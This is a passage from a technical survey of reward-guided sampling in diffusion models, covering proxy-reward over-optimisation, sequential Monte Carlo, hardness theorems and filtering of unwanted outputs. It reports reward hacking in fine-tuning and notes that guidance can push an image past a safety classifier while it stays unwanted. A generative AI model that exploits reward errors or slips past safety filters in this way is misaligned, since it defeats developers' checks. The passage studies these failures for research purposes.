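### Separating the reward's errors from the sampler's

Dandapanthula and Boffi note that earlier researchers attributed over-optimisation to the complexity of neural rewards or to biases in training. As described earlier, they found that the usual samplers overshoot the posterior even with a correct quadratic reward. The two explanations are compatible, since a sampler can also overshoot the posterior of a wrong reward.

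The one-dimensional Gaussian example can show both errors at once. As before, the model's outputs follow N(0, 1) and the proxy is −(x − 3)². Now suppose the user wants x = 2, so the true reward is −(x − 2)². The error, which is the proxy minus the true reward, is 2x − 5. It keeps growing as x passes 2 and the true reward starts to fall, as with the proxy that overrates long answers. The table uses the earlier formulas for each sampler's mean and variance.

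| λ | Distribution | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pretrained model | −10 | −5 |
| 1 | Exact posterior for the proxy | −1.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 | Approximate guidance, stochastic | −0.41 | −0.60 |
| 1 | Approximate guidance, deterministic | −0.19 | −1.64 |
| 5 | Exact posterior for the proxy | −0.17 | −0.62 |
| 5 | Approximate guidance, stochastic | −0.05 | −1.05 |
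| 5 | Approximate guidance, deterministic | −0.22 | −2.16 |

Even with exact sampling, the true reward peaks at about λ = 1.3 and then falls, so a quadratic proxy is enough to reproduce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. Approximate guidance makes the over-optimisation worse. At λ = 1, the deterministic sampler has the highest proxy reward of the three samplers and the lowest true reward.

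A sampler's bias can therefore explain why outputs have higher proxy reward or less variety than samples from the posterior, even when the reward has no errors. It can't explain why people dislike an output with a high reward, because that requires an error in the reward. A neural network's complexity creates more places for such errors, including patterns that no person would notice. When Dandapanthula and Boffi's ImageReward pictures lost objects named in the prompt, sampler bias and reward errors could each have contributed, and nobody has measured how much each did.

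### Improving the reward

One remedy is to combine several imperfect proxies. If k proxies have errors of equal variance and every pair of errors has correlation c, averaging the proxies multiplies the error variance by c + (1 − c)/k. With c = 0.5, averaging ten proxies reduces the variance to 55% of its original value, and adding more cannot reduce it below 50%. Averaging therefore helps less when the proxies share training data or overrate the same things.

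Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026), in *Steered Not Stirred*, learn how to combine the proxies instead of averaging them. Their method, MARTINI, collects expensive true rewards, such as laboratory measurements or human rankings, for a small set of outputs. It then fits a function that predicts the true reward from the proxies, and uses this function as the reward in an ordinary guidance method.

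For small λ and a prediction with the right average, they prove that

KL(correct posterior ‖ posterior for the prediction) ≈ ½ λ² × (mean squared error of the prediction)

This agrees with the semantic noising formula but doesn't require Gaussian rewards. The mean squared error can't be smaller than the variance in the true reward that the proxies can't predict. If the true reward has a variance of 1 and the proxies explain 0.6 of it, the error is at least 0.4. Guiding with the best prediction still raises the true reward by about 0.6λ, compared with λ for a perfect reward, so guidance can help even when the proxies leave much of the variance unexplained. Sargood and colleagues report samples closer to the correct posterior in tests on text and ImageNet images, and more accurate and physically valid predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins.

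Fitting a prediction also corrects for noise in a single proxy. In the first Gaussian example, where R and δ both had variance 1, the best prediction of R is half the proxy. At λ = 3, using this prediction halves the KL divergence from the correct posterior, from 4.5 to 2.25 nats, but it also halves the gain in true reward, from 3 to 1.5.

A low average error is less reassuring at high λ. Suppose the proxy gives all outputs the same, correct reward, except for one in a million, which it overrates by 20. The mean squared error is only 0.0004, but at λ = 1 the posterior gives the overrated outputs 99.8% of the probability. A small feedback set drawn from the pretrained model would probably contain none of them.

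Pessimistic rewards address this problem by lowering the scores of outputs for which the training data provide little evidence. A common version subtracts a penalty when the members of an ensemble disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that both ensembles and pessimism reduce over-optimisation, and a proof that a pessimistic estimate can succeed where the plain one fails, provided the comparisons cover the relevant outputs. Disagreement doesn't reveal errors that all members of the ensemble share, and pessimism also lowers the scores of good but unusual outputs.

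Capping the reward guarantees that the posterior exists, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can itself cause errors when extreme values are real. For instance, a trading system with capped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Developers can also collect new labels on the outputs that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round add up to a total d. Splitting a run into k rounds, with a new proxy for each, would then raise the final gold reward by β d log k. The new labels reduce the decline caused by moving away from the training data, but independent noise in the labels remains.

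## Can the true posterior be sampled, and at what cost?

Rejection sampling draws from the posterior exactly, provided the pretrained model itself is accurate. It uses only finished outputs and an upper limit r_max on the reward:

1. Generate an output x with the unguided model.
2. Keep it with probability exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)).
3. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

The second step does the job of the imaginary judge described earlier, so the outputs that remain follow the posterior. The expected number of draws for each output kept is

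exp(λ r_max) / Z

where Z is again the average of exp(λ r) over the model's outputs. The logarithm of this number equals KL(p* ‖ p) + λ (r_max − average reward under p*), so the cost grows at least exponentially with the distance between the posterior and the pretrained model.

For the three pictures with rewards of 0, 2 and 4, rejection sampling takes 26 draws on average at λ = 1 and 98 at λ = 3. The average never exceeds 100, because the model produces the superb picture 1% of the time. For the one-dimensional Gaussian example with a = 3, rejection sampling takes an average of 35 draws at λ = 1 and 198 at λ = 5. For ten independent copies of that example, the average at λ = 1 is 35¹⁰, or more than 10¹⁵ draws.

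In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) bound the number of random draws needed to sample the posterior given m linear measurements with Gaussian noise of standard deviation β. They scale the problem so that each measured quantity is typically about 1 in size. A random draw then agrees with one measurement, to within the noise, with probability roughly β. In the worst case it agrees with all m with probability roughly βᵐ, so the number of draws needed grows at most like (C/β)ᵐ for some constant C. They also prove that errors in the unguided sampler do little harm if they are much smaller than the measurement noise.

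### Weighting and copying trajectories

Rejection sampling does a full denoising run for every output it throws away. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead drops unpromising runs partway and copies the others. It runs K trajectories, called particles, in parallel. After each denoising step, it weights every particle and draws K new particles from the old ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.

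The Twisted Diffusion Sampler, introduced in 2023, combines this with ordinary guidance. Oh and colleagues give its weight for a step from xₜ to the next state xₛ:

w = [p(xₛ | xₜ) / m(xₛ | xₜ)] × exp(λ r(x̂ₛ) − λ r(x̂ₜ))

Here p(xₛ | xₜ) is the step's probability under the unguided model, m(xₛ | xₜ) is its probability under the guided sampler, and x̂ is the predicted output, averaged over possible endings. The ratio p/m cancels the effect of the guidance, and the exponential gives more weight to particles whose predicted output has improved.

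When the weights along a whole trajectory are multiplied, each intermediate reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign in the exponent, so it cancels. If the sampler also weights the starting noise by exp(λ r(x̂₁)), the product is exp(λ r(x₀)) times the correction for guidance, which is the weight that the posterior requires. Diffusion posterior sampling uses the same average ending x̂ but converges to the wrong distribution. In SMC, a poor estimate wastes particles but doesn't change the target, so the distribution of the particles still converges to the posterior as K goes to infinity.

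Two later methods change parts of this recipe. Feynman-Kac steering (2025) usually leaves the denoising steps unguided and uses the reward only in the weights, so it also works when the reward has no gradient. Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), from the 2025 paper *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, raises the reward strength gradually from 0 at the start of sampling to λ at the end, because early predictions carry little information about the finished output. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) states that any weighted average over DAS's particles converges to the posterior average as the number of particles grows.

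### What happens with few particles

With a limited number of particles, a few can end up with almost all the weight. Suppose we draw ordinary outputs in the Gaussian example, with a = 3 and λ = 1, and weight them by exp(λ r). By the usual measure of effective sample size, about 15 weighted draws are equivalent to one posterior sample. With ten independent copies of the example, about 5 × 10¹¹ draws are needed. SMC reduces the problem by spreading the weighting over many steps.

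Copying particles also reduces variety. Even when 16 particles have equal weights, one round of resampling keeps only about ten of them on average and fills the rest of the new set with duplicates. Fresh noise then separates the copies, but late in sampling it can change only fine details. The final images may therefore be nearly identical, even if the posterior contains many different scenes.

Oh and colleagues argue that the worst shortage occurs at the first step, when all particles are random noise. They prove that if only a fraction ε of starting noises lead to a predicted output in the high-reward region, and the reward gap is large enough, the KL divergence between the ideal and actual starting distributions is at least of order log(1/ε). The number of particles needed can grow exponentially with this divergence, so if one starting noise in a million leads to the high-reward region,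 sampling may require about a million particles. Later weighting can only copy particles that are already present. DAS faces the same limit because it also starts from ordinary noise.

Their remedy, called PATHS, searches for better starting noise with several Markov chains at once. One chain uses the full reward strength λ, and the others use λ/2, λ/4 and so on. The weaker chains move easily between regions but don't settle on the best outputs. From time to time, PATHS proposes to exchange the states of two neighbouring chains. If their reward strengths are λ₁ > λ₂ and their predicted outputs have rewards r₁ and r₂, it accepts with probability

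min(1, exp((λ₁ − λ₂)(r₂ − r₁)))

The stronger chain therefore always accepts a better state that the weaker one finds. Oh and colleagues report higher rewards than with the Twisted Diffusion Sampler or DAS when the prompt specifies a layout or a number of objects, especially for complex prompts.

Another remedy is to improve the guided steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that if the sampler knew the exact look-ahead function, every trajectory would have the same weight, so no particle would be wasted. Their method, TRI-TSMC, trains a small network to approximate that function. It runs SMC with the current network, weights the resulting trajectories, and fits the next version of the network to them. To keep a few trajectories from dominating the fit, it raises the weights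 to a power below 1, chosen to limit the KL distance each update moves.

They compared it with Feynman-Kac steering and best-of-n on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward. They used GenEval and HPS, another preference score, as checks.

| Method | Trajectories | ImageReward | HPS | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1 | 0.233 | 0.246 | 0.428 |
| Best-of-n | 4 | 0.750 | 0.267 | 0.599 |
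| Feynman-Kac steering | 4 | 0.718 | 0.261 | 0.553 |
| Best-of-n | 8 | 0.945 | 0.276 | 0.670 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 8 | 0.930 | 0.270 | 0.630 |
| TRI-TSMC | 8, in two rounds | 0.979 | 0.270 | 0.601 |

The ImageReward and HPS figures are for the best image in each set. With so few particles, Feynman-Kac steering did no better than generating the same number of independent images and keeping the best one. TRI-TSMC had the highest ImageReward, but not the highest HPS or GenEval score.

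In a test on text, with a reward for fluency, Feynman-Kac steering beat best-of-n. With 48 trajectories, it reached a perplexity of 36.7, against 44.1 for best-of-n and 104.4 without steering (lower is more fluent). TRI-TSMC reached 29.8. Variety fell along with perplexity. The share of distinct word pairs was 0.92 without steering, 0.85 for best-of-n, 0.83 for Feynman-Kac steering and 0.77 for TRI-TSMC. Any posterior for this reward would also favour some texts over others, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the loss of variety is excessive.

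DAS has the best reported combination of reward and variety. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared it with methods that fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score. The comparison used LPIPS-A to measure how different the images look from one another and ImageReward to check their quality.

| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | LPIPS-A | ImageReward |
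|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO (reinforcement learning) | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT (follows the reward's gradient) | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DAS matched DRaFT's aesthetic score with no measured loss of variety, and its ImageReward rose instead of falling. This is good evidence that a high reward doesn't require the collapse seen in the fine-tuned models. It doesn't test calibration, because there were no posterior samples to compare with, and a posterior at this reward level could well be less varied than the pretrained model.

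### Averaging over simulated endings

Calibrated Bayesian Guidance, the method of Geyfman and colleagues that did well in the classifier test, estimates the exact guided score directly. At each noisy state xₜ, it simulates K endings with the unguided model and computes

guided score ≈ (αₜ × weighted average of x₀ − xₜ) / σₜ²

where each ending has weight exp(λ r(x₀)). This is Tweedie's formula with the ordinary average replaced by the reward-weighted average. Since λ sits inside the weights, changing it gives the correct tempered posterior and avoids the error that comes from multiplying the guidance term by a scale. The reward doesn't need a gradient.

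As the number of simulated endings, K, grows, the estimate converges to the exact score. With a small K, often only a handful of the endings have much weight, and the sampler may miss a good region. If a good region holds 0.1% of the model's probability, there is a 60% chance that 512 endings simulated from pure noise all miss it. The sampler draws new endings at every step, so it has more chances to find the region while the noise is high.

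Geyfman and colleagues also derive a version that differentiates the reward, the plug-in estimate discussed earlier. It has the same limit but did worse, with an average classifier accuracy of 0.681 across the five Bayesian problems, compared with 0.527 for the version without gradients. One reason is that the reward's gradients can still be large at the best endings, because the reward is flat only very close to its maximum. A few samples then produce a disproportionately large push, while an average of endings stays within the range of those endings.

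Simulating the endings takes most of the computation. For the black-hole images, Geyfman and colleagues used K = 512 endings with up to 50 denoising steps each, so every step of the main run takes up to 25,600 network evaluations. If the main run has 100 steps, one image takes up to about 2.6 million evaluations, compared with 100 without guidance. The endings are independent, so a GPU can process many at once, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

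Few-step look-ahead models are meant to remove the inner loop. GLASS flows and Diamond maps, described earlier, produce an ending in one or a few network evaluations. According to Geyfman and colleagues, Meta Flow Maps, a 2026 method focused on image synthesis, trains few-step models to evaluate the same two estimators. With one evaluation per ending, 512 endings would take 512 evaluations per step instead of 25,600.

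A faster look-ahead model doesn't reduce the number of endings needed, and it adds error. If the model generates endings with slightly wrong frequencies, averaging more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. Takakura and colleagues note that their otherwise unbiased estimator becomes biased when it uses approximate samplers such as GLASS flows and Diamond maps, though they found it effective in experiments.

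### Training the guidance into the model

Fine-tuning moves the cost from sampling to training. Stochastic control treats the guidance as a force u(xₜ, t) added to the reverse SDE, and looks for the force that maximises

average reward − (1/λ) × average of ∫ ‖u‖² / (2g(t)²) dt

The integral is the KL divergence between guided and unguided trajectories, so a strong force increases it more where the process adds little fresh noise. If the noise schedule makes the finished output independent of the starting noise, as described earlier, the best force is g(t)² ∇ log hₜ, and the outputs follow the posterior.

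Adjoint matching, introduced in 2024, trains a network to supply this force. It simulates trajectories with the current network, takes the reward's gradient at each finished output, and carries it backwards along the trajectory. The network then learns to predict the result at every noisy state. If training reaches the optimum and the network can represent it, sampling from the posterior takes no more computation than ordinary sampling. A new reward or a different λ requires new training. Lee and colleagues say such methods are effective at raising reward and limiting over-optimisation but need a differentiable reward.

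A model can lose variety during finite training even when the posterior minimises its training objective. In *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, Ou, Si and colleagues (2026) train a model q to minimise the variance of log(p exp(λ r)/q), the logarithm of the weight that SMC would give its samples. This variance is zero when q is the posterior, because the ratio is then the same for every output. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the preference score HPSv2, one version of the method raised the score from 0.237 to 0.282, but a measure of variety fell from 0.439 to 0.292 and images matched their prompts slightly less well. Another version reached a score of 0.272 and kept more variety, at 0.367. Ou and colleagues conclude that the method is susceptible to reward hacking.

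When the training samples come from q itself, the variance doesn't reflect the kinds of image that q should produce but never does. In the three-picture example, a model that always produces the superb picture has zero variance on its own samples. The proof therefore requires training samples that cover everything the pretrained model can produce.

Lee and colleagues try to avoid this with DAV, a method that alternates search and training. It first uses guidance and importance sampling to find varied outputs with high rewards, then trains the model to make those outputs more likely. The training objective penalises the model for leaving out any kind of output that the search found. After 100 rounds, the model had an aesthetic score of 8.04 and an LPIPS-A of 0.53. It beat DRaFT on both measures but was less varied than DAS. Because each search starts from the newly trained model, the reward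 counts again in every round. With exact search and training, and no discounting of the reward, k rounds would give p(x) exp(kλ r(x)), a posterior with k times the original reward strength.

### Giving up the posterior

Steepest Guidance, the method of Takakura and colleagues, aims for a higher average reward. Suppose the sampler guides over a short interval and runs unguided afterwards. The best push, after subtracting a KL cost, follows the gradient of the expected reward E[r(x₀) | xₜ]. The sampler estimates it by simulating k endings and averaging

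r(x₀) × ∇ log p(x₀ | xₜ)

where the gradient is with respect to xₜ and comes from the model's score. With exact endings, this estimate has no bias even for k = 1, because it contains no logarithm of an average. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable.

Takakura and colleagues prove that guidance never lowers the average reward, and that if it raises the reward by Δ, the guided trajectories diverge from the unguided ones by λΔ/2 nats. At λ = 10, for example, a gain of 0.4 comes with a divergence of 2 nats. The finished outputs diverge from the pretrained distribution by at most this much, because different trajectories can end in the same output.

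One experiment compared Steepest Guidance with DOIT, which estimates the exact guidance term from a few simulated endings, and SVDD, which chooses among candidate states at each step. Each method generated 32 images for the prompt "A portrait photo of a golden-yellow lion", using 4 or 8 simulated endings per step. On FLUX.1, the average ImageReward was 0.05 without guidance, 0.45 with DOIT, 0.92 with SVDD and 1.66 with Steepest Guidance. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the averages were −0.39, 0.10, 0.68 and 0.86, in the same order. Comparing averages is a fair test of a method that aims to raise the average reward, but a posterior sampler shouldn't exceed the average that its λ implies.

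The method also handles objectives that no fixed reward r(x) for single outputs can express. One example is the average reward of the worst half of the outputs, which rises only if the poor images improve. Whether an image counts towards this average depends on all the others.

A regularised version moves back toward the posterior by adding a pull along the pretrained model's score and increasing the fresh noise. Takakura and colleagues prove that it approaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective as the guidance gets stronger, under certain conditions, including a concave objective and distributions that a random process can explore quickly. For an ordinary reward, that optimum is the posterior. The exploration condition would be hard to meet if the modes were strongly separated.

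### Posteriors that no fast algorithm can sample

All the methods that converge to the posterior can become very slow, partly because sampling the posterior can itself be a hard problem. For example, a model might generate pages that each show a random password next to its cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. Generating such a page is easy because the model can pick a password first and then compute its hash. But if a user supplies the hash and asks for the password, a correct posterior sampler has to reverse the hash.

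Gupta and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but can't invert in polynomial time, even for typical inputs. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. They then construct a distribution for which unguided diffusion sampling is fast, but posterior sampling from linear measurements takes superpolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables d. This holds even if the sampler is allowed to be noticeably wrong for a tenth of the measurements.

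The hard part of the proof is showing that a neural network of reasonable size can learn the scores. If it couldn't, the result would only show that some distributions are hard to model. For each random bit string s, the construction hides the bits of f(s) in the fine structure of Gaussian numbers. Each number lies on an evenly spaced grid, and a bit of f(s) determines whether that grid is shifted by half a step. At high noise, the grid disappears and the data look like simple, independent numbers. At low noise, s can be read from the noisy state, so the network can compute f(s) and determine which grid applies. The scores are therefore easy to learn at every noise level. A measurement that shows only the grids reveals f(s), and sampling the remaining variables then requires inverting f.

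The theorem applies to all algorithms, so SMC needs more than a polynomial number of particles in such cases, whatever weights it uses.

### Is rejection sampling close to the best possible?

Gupta and colleagues prove a stronger result under the stronger assumption that inverting some one-way function on m bits takes time exponential in m. Posterior sampling from m measurements can then also take time exponential in m. For the construction used in the proof, rejection sampling takes 2 to the power of O(m log log d), times a polynomial in d. Since log log d is small for realistic d, no general method can be much faster than rejection sampling.

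Gupta and colleagues don't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions on n variables, takes time exponential in n. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The new algorithms still rule out some of the functions that could have satisfied Gupta and colleagues' stronger assumption.

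To invert a function, we can write the circuit that computes it as a 3-SAT problem with roughly one variable per logic gate. If the circuit for m bits has a number of gates proportional to m, the new algorithms can invert the function in less than exponential time. If it has m² gates, the 3-SAT problem has about m² variables, and a running time that is subexponential in m² can still be longer than 2ᵐ. Functions with larger circuits may therefore still be exponentially hard to invert. The claim that rejection sampling is nearly optimal now depends on at least one such function being exponentially hard to invert.

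The refutation has a clearer effect on very simple functions. Gupta and colleagues remark that their theorems extend to shallow score networks if a shallow network can compute the one-way function, and that many candidate one-way functions have constant-depth circuits. Each output bit of those circuits depends on a fixed number of input bits, so the number of gates is proportional to m. These functions can no longer support the exponential result, but they can still support the superpolynomial one, because the new 3-SAT algorithms don't run in polynomial time and P versus NP remains open.

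### Rewards that allow efficient sampling

For some rewards, the exact guided score has a simple formula. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, prove that any linear reward r(x) = v · x allows efficient posterior sampling. In the notation used here, the guided score is

λv/αₜ + (the model's score at the point xₜ + σₜ² λv/αₜ)

The density of the noisy data is an average of Gaussians, one centred around each clean output. Multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function only moves its centre and changes its height, so the guided density is a shifted copy of the original density times a simple exponential. A sampler therefore needs only one network evaluation per step, without simulating the remaining steps to a clean output.

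For the earlier model with outputs −1 and +1, with r(x) = x, λ = 1, αₜ = 0.6 and σₜ = 0.8, the formula gives 0.71 at xₜ = 0, which matches the exact value. At λ = 5, the formula evaluates the score at 5.3, far outside the range of ordinary noisy states. A trained network may be inaccurate there, whereas Moitra and colleagues assume exact scores. The reward also has to be linear in the variables that the model denoises, so the formula doesn't apply to the blueness of a FLUX.1 image.

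Quadratic rewards can be easy or hard depending on their sign. Suppose the reward is ½‖Lx‖², which grows in either direction along a few chosen axes. For a vector z of independent standard Gaussian numbers,

exp(½‖Lx‖²) = average over z of exp(z · Lx)

The posterior is therefore a mixture of posteriors for linear rewards. The algorithm draws a suitable z, then samples with the linear formula. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of axes but only polynomially with the size of the data.

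A negative quadratic reward along a single axis is enough to make sampling hard. Moitra and colleagues show this with the partition problem, which asks whether a list of d whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Their model produces d independent values of ±1, each assigning one number to a group, and their reward is −(d + 5) times the squared difference between the sums. An equal split has a reward of 0, and any other split has at most −(d + 5). There are fewer than 2ᵈ other splits, so together they have less than 1/200 of the weight of a single equal split. If an equal split exists, a posterior sampler almost always finds one.

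A fast sampler for every such reward would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in randomised polynomial time, which most researchers consider impossible. This argument doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. However, the partition problem is hard only when the whole numbers are exponentially large, so the reward corresponds to an extraordinarily precise measurement. For one measurement with ordinary noise β, taken from a typical output of the model, rejection sampling needs only about 1/β draws. Moitra and colleagues doubt that a sampler could run in time polynomial in the size of the reward's coefficients, but they leave the question open.

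A follow-up paper, *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026), extends the efficient cases to any sufficiently smooth convex reward that depends on a few combinations of the variables. It bounds the reward from above by the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions. The posterior for this bound is a mixture of the posteriors for linear rewards, and rejection sampling corrects for the difference between the bound and the reward.

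They also show that a different measure of closeness can make a hard problem easy. Under a KL penalty, the solution changes how often each output occurs. A Wasserstein penalty instead penalises the distance that each output moves. The sampler therefore generates an ordinary output x and replaces it with the y that maximises the reward minus the penalty for moving from x to y. For concave rewards, including the negative quadratics above, standard optimisation methods find this y quickly.

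The resulting distribution differs from the posterior. In their example, the model has two equally likely modes at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². The posterior reduces the left mode's probability to about 11%. The Wasserstein method, with a penalty of 0.15 times the squared distance moved, shifts every output x to 1 + x/2. The left mode keeps half the samples but is now centred at 0, where the pretrained model hardly ever produces anything. A similar change to an image model could produce pictures halfway between two realistic ones.

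### Why natural data may be easier

Worst-case theorems show that no fast method works for every model and measurement. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people routinely get decent results from approximate posterior samplers, and that their example, which comes from a one-way function, is "not very 'nice'". Filling in the missing part of a photograph doesn't usually require inverting such a function, because edges and textures continue in predictable ways and many different completions are acceptable. A proof that posterior sampling is fast for such data would have to rely on a property that the cryptographic examples lack.

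Posterior sampling can be hard even when the data distribution is simple. Bruna and Han (2024), in *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, give a more direct hardness argument in which the model again produces independent values of ±1, and its exact denoiser is a short formula applied to each value separately. Linear measurements couple these values, which makes the posterior an Ising model, a physics model of interacting magnets. There is strong evidence that this coupling makes some Ising models hard to sample.

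Bruna and Han also find conditions under which sampling is provably efficient. Their method, tilted transport, relies on a Gaussian log-likelihood and the log-density of a diffusion model's noise both being quadratic. It converts the original posterior into one with a stronger quadratic term that favours a single region, samples that, and uses the model's denoiser to convert the samples back exactly. If the new posterior has a single, sufficiently steep peak, Langevin sampling converges quickly.

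Whether this happens depends on the data, the noise level, and how evenly the measurements cover the variables. Very noisy measurements barely change the pretrained distribution, while very precise ones that cover every direction leave only a small region to explore. For Ising models, the method works up to a threshold, and theoretical evidence suggests that no fast algorithm exists beyond it. When the condition fails, the converted problem is still easier than the original, and another sampler can be applied to it. These guarantees apply to linear measurements with Gaussian noise, so they don't cover learned rewards such as ImageReward.

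## Can guidance be relied on to control a model?

A developer who uses guidance to control a model's outputs needs to know what each setting will do and how often, at most, unwanted outputs will still appear. The developer also needs evidence that the sampler and the reward were tested on inputs like those they will be used on.

With exact posterior sampling, increasing the reward strength λ never lowers the average reward, because the average reward changes with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the posterior, which can't be negative. But increasing the guidance scale γ can raise or lower the average reward, depending on the sampler. In the Gaussian example, increasing γ from 2 to 5 lowered the deterministic sampler's average reward but raised the stochastic sampler's.

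Guidance also tends to apply the reward to inputs outside the range it was tested on, such as the blurry averages that appear early in sampling. A reward can lose accuracy after a much smaller change in its inputs. Hu, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization via Guidance Sampling of Diffusion Models*, optimised the settings of a simulated fusion reactor, using a reward from a network that detects a desirable plasma state. The network was right 85% of the time on data from a real reactor, but only 72% of the time on the simulated data used to score the sampler's outputs.

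### How often unwanted outputs remain

Suppose the pretrained model produces unwanted outputs with probability p, and the reward is −R for these and 0 for all others. The posterior multiplies the probability of every unwanted output by exp(−λR) and rescales the total to 1. Unwanted outputs therefore still appear with probability

p exp(−λR) / (1 − p + p exp(−λR))

If p is 1/2, reducing the probability of an unwanted output to one in a million takes a λR of about 13.8. Once unwanted outputs are rare, each further increase of 2.3 in λR makes them ten times rarer. But the result depends heavily on p.

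| Unwanted outputs without guidance | Unwanted outputs at λR = 13.8 | λR needed for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 in 100 million | 9.2 |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 13.8 |
| 99.99% | about 1 in 100 | 23.0 |

For a text-to-image model, p depends on the prompt. A setting that looks safe on ordinary prompts may fail when someone finds a prompt for which the pretrained model almost always produces a forbidden image.

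The usual forms of guidance have no such formula. For instance, with two equally common modes and a step-shaped penalty, plug-in guidance leaves the unwanted mode at 50% however large R is. Sampling close to the posterior isn't enough to guarantee a very low probability either. In the classifier tests described earlier, even calibrated guidance gave some set of outputs a probability that was off by at least 5 percentage points on average. An error of that size in the probability of unwanted outputs would be far larger than a target of one in a million.

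Developers can instead measure the rate directly. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, give a formula for the number of samples needed. To find every category of output that has probability q or more, with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

the larger of N and log(δ/N) / log(1 − q)

independent samples, where N is the number of categories. With two categories (acceptable and unwanted), q of one in a million and 95% confidence, this comes to 3.7 million samples. If none of them is unwanted, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The formula assumes nothing about how the model works, so it also applies to a guided sampler, but the result holds only for the prompts and settings that the developer sampled.

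Cheng and colleagues argue that people who steer generative models usually assume the models can be controlled. They test whether a user can reach a desired result from one starting prompt, whether this works from every starting prompt, and whether the output follows the setting. Their experiments tried to control language and image models mainly with prompts rather than guidance. Success varied greatly between models and tasks, and the models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks.

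### Filtering finished outputs

A filter runs a classifier on each finished output and discards those it flags. If the classifier is perfect, no unwanted outputs remain. If it misses a fraction m of them and never flags an acceptable output, the unwanted share of what gets through is

pm / (1 − p + pm)

With p = 1% and m = 5%, this is about 1 in 2,000. The exact posterior has the same limit if its reward comes from the same classifier, because outputs that the classifier misses receive no penalty at any λ. Reaching one in a million would require a classifier that misses about 1 in 10,000 unwanted outputs.

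Filtering takes very little extra computation when few of the model's outputs are unwanted. If 1% are unwanted, the model generates about 1.01 outputs for each one it delivers. If 99.99% are unwanted, a filter that misses 5% of them passes about one output in 20, and 99.8% of what it passes is unwanted. A developer can guard against this by refusing the request when the filter rejects most candidates, but guidance produces no comparable warning.

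Approximate guidance may also make it more common for unwanted images to get past the classifier. A filter misses only unwanted images that the model happened to generate, whereas guidance follows the classifier's gradient and can turn a flagged image into one that is still unwanted but no longer flagged. If a developer uses both, the filter should be a separate classifier with different weaknesses, because guidance has already optimised the images against the first one.

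### Planning with a diffusion model

Guidance can also be used to choose a robot's actions. Older planning methods learn a model of the environment and use it to search for the best sequence of actions. Janner, Du and colleagues note in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) that strong search methods exploit errors in the learned model, so the plans "often look more like adversarial examples than optimal trajectories".

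Their alternative, Diffuser, is a diffusion model trained on recorded trajectories. It represents a plan as a table with one column for each time step, containing the robot's state and action. The planner works as follows:

1. Fill the table with noise and denoise all the columns together.
2. At each denoising step, shift the plan along the gradient of a network that predicts its total reward, and reset the first column to the robot's current state.
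3. Carry out the first action of the finished plan, observe the new state and plan again.

The stated target is the pretrained distribution of plans multiplied by the exponential of their total reward, which is the posterior with λ = 1. But the second step multiplies the gradient by a guidance scale, and the network predicts reward from noisy plans. If the network is trained to minimise squared error, it learns the average reward of the clean plans that a noisy plan could become. Its gradient lacks the discount that exact guidance applies while the final plan is uncertain.

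On simulated walking and running tasks, Diffuser averaged 77.5, compared with 51.9 for direct imitation of the data and 77.6 for CQL, an established reinforcement learning method. In mazes, it averaged 119.5, compared with 47.0 for the best of the other methods. But the maze planner fixed the start and goal and used the model to fill in the path between them, without a reward gradient. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only to predict the environment and planned with a conventional search method, the result was no better than random.

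Later work suggests that planners can often do without guidance. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models. They found that generating several unguided plans and choosing the best with a separate network can beat guided sampling. Their planner, Diffusion Veteran, which selects plans this way, scored 83.2 in mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through, compared with 13.3 for Diffuser. Selection doesn't explain the whole difference, because Diffusion Veteran also uses a different network design, plans in longer steps and computes actions separately from states. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists distributional shift, meaning plans that depart from the training data, and poor sample selection among the weaknesses of existing guided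 planners.

### When the posterior itself is too optimistic

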